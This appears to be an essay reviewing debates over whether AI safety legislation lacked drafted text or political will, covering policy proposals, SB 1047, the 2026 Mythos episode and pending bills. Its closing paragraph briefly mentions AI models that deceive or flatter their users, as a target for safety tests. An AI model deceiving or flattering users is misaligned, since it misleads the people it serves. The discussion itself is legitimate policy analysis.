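Green-Lowe listed eleven policies that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out in enough detail. Only about half would need new legislation. One reader replied that the field should have many more ideas than drafts, because a few policies probably do most of the good and some promising ones turn out to be harmful or impractical. The reader, who wasn't a policy professional, gave quick verdicts on most of the list, seven of which are in the table.

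| Policy | What was missing | The reader's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust waiver for safety talks between companies | A letter for a Justice Department official to sign | Good |
| International crisis hotline | A plan for its staff, authority and security | Good |
| Monitoring of large computing clusters | Inspectors, penalties and funding | Good |
| Sharing of windfall profits from AI | A clause for a corporate charter | Good, but not essential |
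| Visas for AI researchers | A bill or regulation | Unclear, because of espionage |
| Compulsory insurance | The amount of coverage, and a bill | Unclear, because insured companies may take more risks |
| Industry standards | Checklists and company scorecards | Doubtful, because they can create false confidence |

Green-Lowe accepted that the field might produce five to ten times as many ideas as drafts. But he objected to spending five to ten times as much time on the ideas, since proposing an idea should be quick and drafting is the hard part.

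Writing a draft is sometimes the best way to screen a policy idea. Whether insurance makes developers careless, for example, depends partly on how much of each loss they must pay themselves, which Green-Lowe admitted the center had never settled. A clearly written visa bill, however, could still leave experts disagreeing about espionage.

Green-Lowe's own list also contains an example of how easily a detail can go wrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had suggested banning autonomous weapons lighter than 400 grams. Green-Lowe suspected that the figure came from an 1868 declaration on exploding musket balls, and objected that someone might build an antipersonnel weapon weighing only 300 grams. But the ban would cover that weapon. A 500-gram weapon would have been a better example, because it would be too heavy for the ban to cover.

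The reader asked whether any organization specialized in turning general proposals into bills, and Green-Lowe knew of none. But the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had drafted much of California's SB 1047 the year before, so the field had some drafting skill by then.

### Bad definitions, and agreement without a bill

Early drafting could also fix a bad rule in place. Dean Ball, the critic of SB 1047, later spent five months in the White House as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan. He told 80,000 Hours that his big concern was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". For example, the Center for AI Policy's 2023 exam-score threshold would have become outdated as law. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research for AI governance, said governments urgently needed such research to carry out their existing proposals. Better wording can't solve the difficulty of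 verifying compliance. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argued that this difficulty makes enforcement at the AI frontier fundamentally different from earlier controls on technology with military uses.

Ball's worry applies better to text that a government has adopted than to a published draft, which binds nobody. Biden's provisional compute threshold, for example, remained in state law after his order ended. By contrast, critics persuaded the center to drop its token test within weeks, before any developer had to obey it. Waiting is also risky, because crises often produce rules whether or not anyone has prepared good ones, as Wilkinson and colleagues note. Romano's criticism of Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that Congress may not examine even old proposals closely in a crisis, so drafters need criticism of their proposals beforehand.

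Another reader, from the French think tank CeSIA, thought broad agreement on the dangers might matter more than any particular bill. The reader wrote that many more people agree on the risks than on the solutions, and that advocates may do harm when each group pushes a different idea. CeSIA was working on "red lines", precise limits on the risks that governments should accept. Green-Lowe replied that he had tried to coordinate American advocates, with some success, but that groups with different funders and principles don't settle on one task just because they share information.

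On September 16, 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) joined the Future of Life Institute, Consumer Reports and others in a letter to Senate leaders (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and continued freedom for states to go further. The groups agreed on these goals but left the definitions, the responsible agency and the penalties to the Senate.

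A month later Politico reported that Anthropic had given lawmakers a confidential draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Companies could pay their own evaluators, and the bill would override some state laws. The signers of the letter may have sent senators private drafts too. If they didn't, a staffer looking for wording would have found the company's draft more useful than the letter.

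### A window too small for binding rules

Leicht's view that the policy window was too small is based more on politics than on drafting. Leicht argued that a law against future dangers imposes paperwork immediately but brings its benefits later, so it creates opponents before it helps anyone. Early warnings can also damage the credibility of the people who give them. Some advocates had used the example of AI-assisted pathogens to make the risk vivid, and they lost credibility when evidence suggested that the danger was still limited.

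In *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* (2025), Leicht added that the movement lacked political leverage. Voters told pollsters they favored safety rules but didn't rank them among their priorities. Neither party had adopted the issue, and the proposals were too politically risky to pass quietly with bipartisan support. A model bill doesn't fix any of these problems, though a milder one might be less risky for its supporters.

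Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on government institutes that test AI models, which met much less resistance. The American institute's record only partly supports this. Gabsherm notes that a reorganization narrowed its mission, so it didn't escape politics. But its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, survived, and *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) described it as the US government's deepest repository of AI expertise.

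Leicht also conceded that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly. People who believed that 2023 was their only chance arguably should have pushed harder. Green-Lowe would presumably add that preparation affects how much advocates can achieve during a political opportunity.

### Three claims that people run together

| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
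| No text existed | Staff who asked for a draft and got none, and no complete bill in anyone's files | A complete draft with a reliable date |
| Text existed, but nobody with power wanted it | Offices that read a complete bill and rejected its policy | A powerful member who adopted a finished bill soon after seeing it |
| Better text would have changed the result | A sponsor with enough votes who lost them because the wording was missing or faulty | Well-drafted bills that failed for lack of votes |

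Green-Lowe's series mixes the first two claims. Under his definition, a policy can be orphaned because nobody has drafted it or because nobody is promoting a good draft. He also described the value of governance work as roughly the quality of the ideas multiplied by the power of the advocacy, so even good drafting has no value if the advocacy has no power.

Whether the first claim is true depends on the date and the subject. Wasil's meetings support it for a federal licensing bill in mid-2023, but it was false for such a bill by April 2024.

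The Center for AI Policy's failure to find a sponsor is some evidence for the second claim, but the offices it met haven't published their reasons. Some may have wanted a milder bill, which would support the third claim instead. California's SB 53 is clearer evidence for the second claim because it left out outside audits, even though SB 1047 already had wording for them. Before Illinois required audits, Miles Brundage complained in *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy* that nobody outside an AI company had to check whether the company followed its own safety policy.

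The third claim is much harder to support because it concerns something that didn't happen. The most useful evidence would be testimony from a committee chair who had the votes but ran out of time waiting for wording. Gabsherm's cybersecurity example is a federal commission that published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public in 2020. The government carried out roughly 80% of them over the next five years. But members of Congress sat on the commission, so the recommendations already had political support by the time of the disclosure, and it's hard to separate the effect of that support from the effect of having recommendations ready.

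### What is scarce in 2026

Attention returned in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that companies with early access thought could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. In June, Trump issued an order on voluntary access to new models. Less than two weeks later, according to Leicht and Phillips-Robins, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and stopped OpenAI from releasing its latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month.

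By September, senators from both parties were preparing to introduce a safety bill, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The day before that report, OpenAI's global affairs chief called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI has a stake in whether lawmakers accept imperfect wording, because it would have to obey the resulting law.

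The head of CeSIA argued that summer that the obstacle was a lack of belief among the few hundred people who decide policy. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that, in the writer's experience, the typical senior policymaker had never had a real conversation about catastrophic AI risk. Of 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI, fewer than 1% explicitly mentioned existential risks. The essay acknowledges that raising awareness can backfire when advocates have no concrete requests, but argues that they now have plenty ready. The writer disclosed an interest, since CeSIA does the kind of advocacy the essay urges donors to fund.

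It counts about 40 members of Congress who have publicly discussed loss of control or AI that matches human abilities, up from a handful in early 2023, and gives a doubling time of five and a half months. That rate can describe only part of the period, because going from five to 40 takes three doublings, which over some 40 months means one every 13 months.

Gabsherm agreed that ideas weren't scarce: "The proposals exist. The positioning is what is missing." By positioning, gabsherm meant short proposals that the right staffers have already seen, from people they already trust. *You, yes you, need a February 2020 checklist for AI policy* identified a more practical gap. Its author asked people in the field what they would do if AI suddenly became the country's most important issue, and they talked about flying to Washington and contacting everyone they knew. The paper called for every AI organization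 to keep a list of specific tasks for its one to three most likely crises and update it twice a year. Some commenters thought the crisis had already begun, and one pointed out that OpenAI had stopped training. Another said a real opening would look more like the aftermath of Pearl Harbor or Sputnik.

Other writers thought the bigger obstacle was the government's limited ability to carry out a law. Bailey (2026) said in *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* that the United States had no reliable way to measure the risk of frontier models and no institution built to do it. Leicht and Phillips-Robins also doubted that the government or outside evaluators could test models at scale before release. A statute can provide money and hiring powers, but it can't produce experienced evaluators by the date it takes effect.

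The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, is better evidence for the importance of political will. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to LawAI, a legal research institute. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that the announcement of Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. The two negotiated intensely for months to produce the draft. A finished bill from an outside group could have saved them some drafting, but they would still have had to negotiate.

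In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht expected another brief window soon after the new Congress takes office in January 2027, before presidential primary campaigns make compromise harder. He advised against preparing one clever bill for everything, because lawmakers will arrive with their own priorities, such as child safety and jobs, and negotiators can easily drop a separate section on frontier models. Advocates could instead improve a child safety bill by replacing its age checks with tests for models that deceive or flatter their users. Someone would still have to write that clause to fit a bill that other people had designed.
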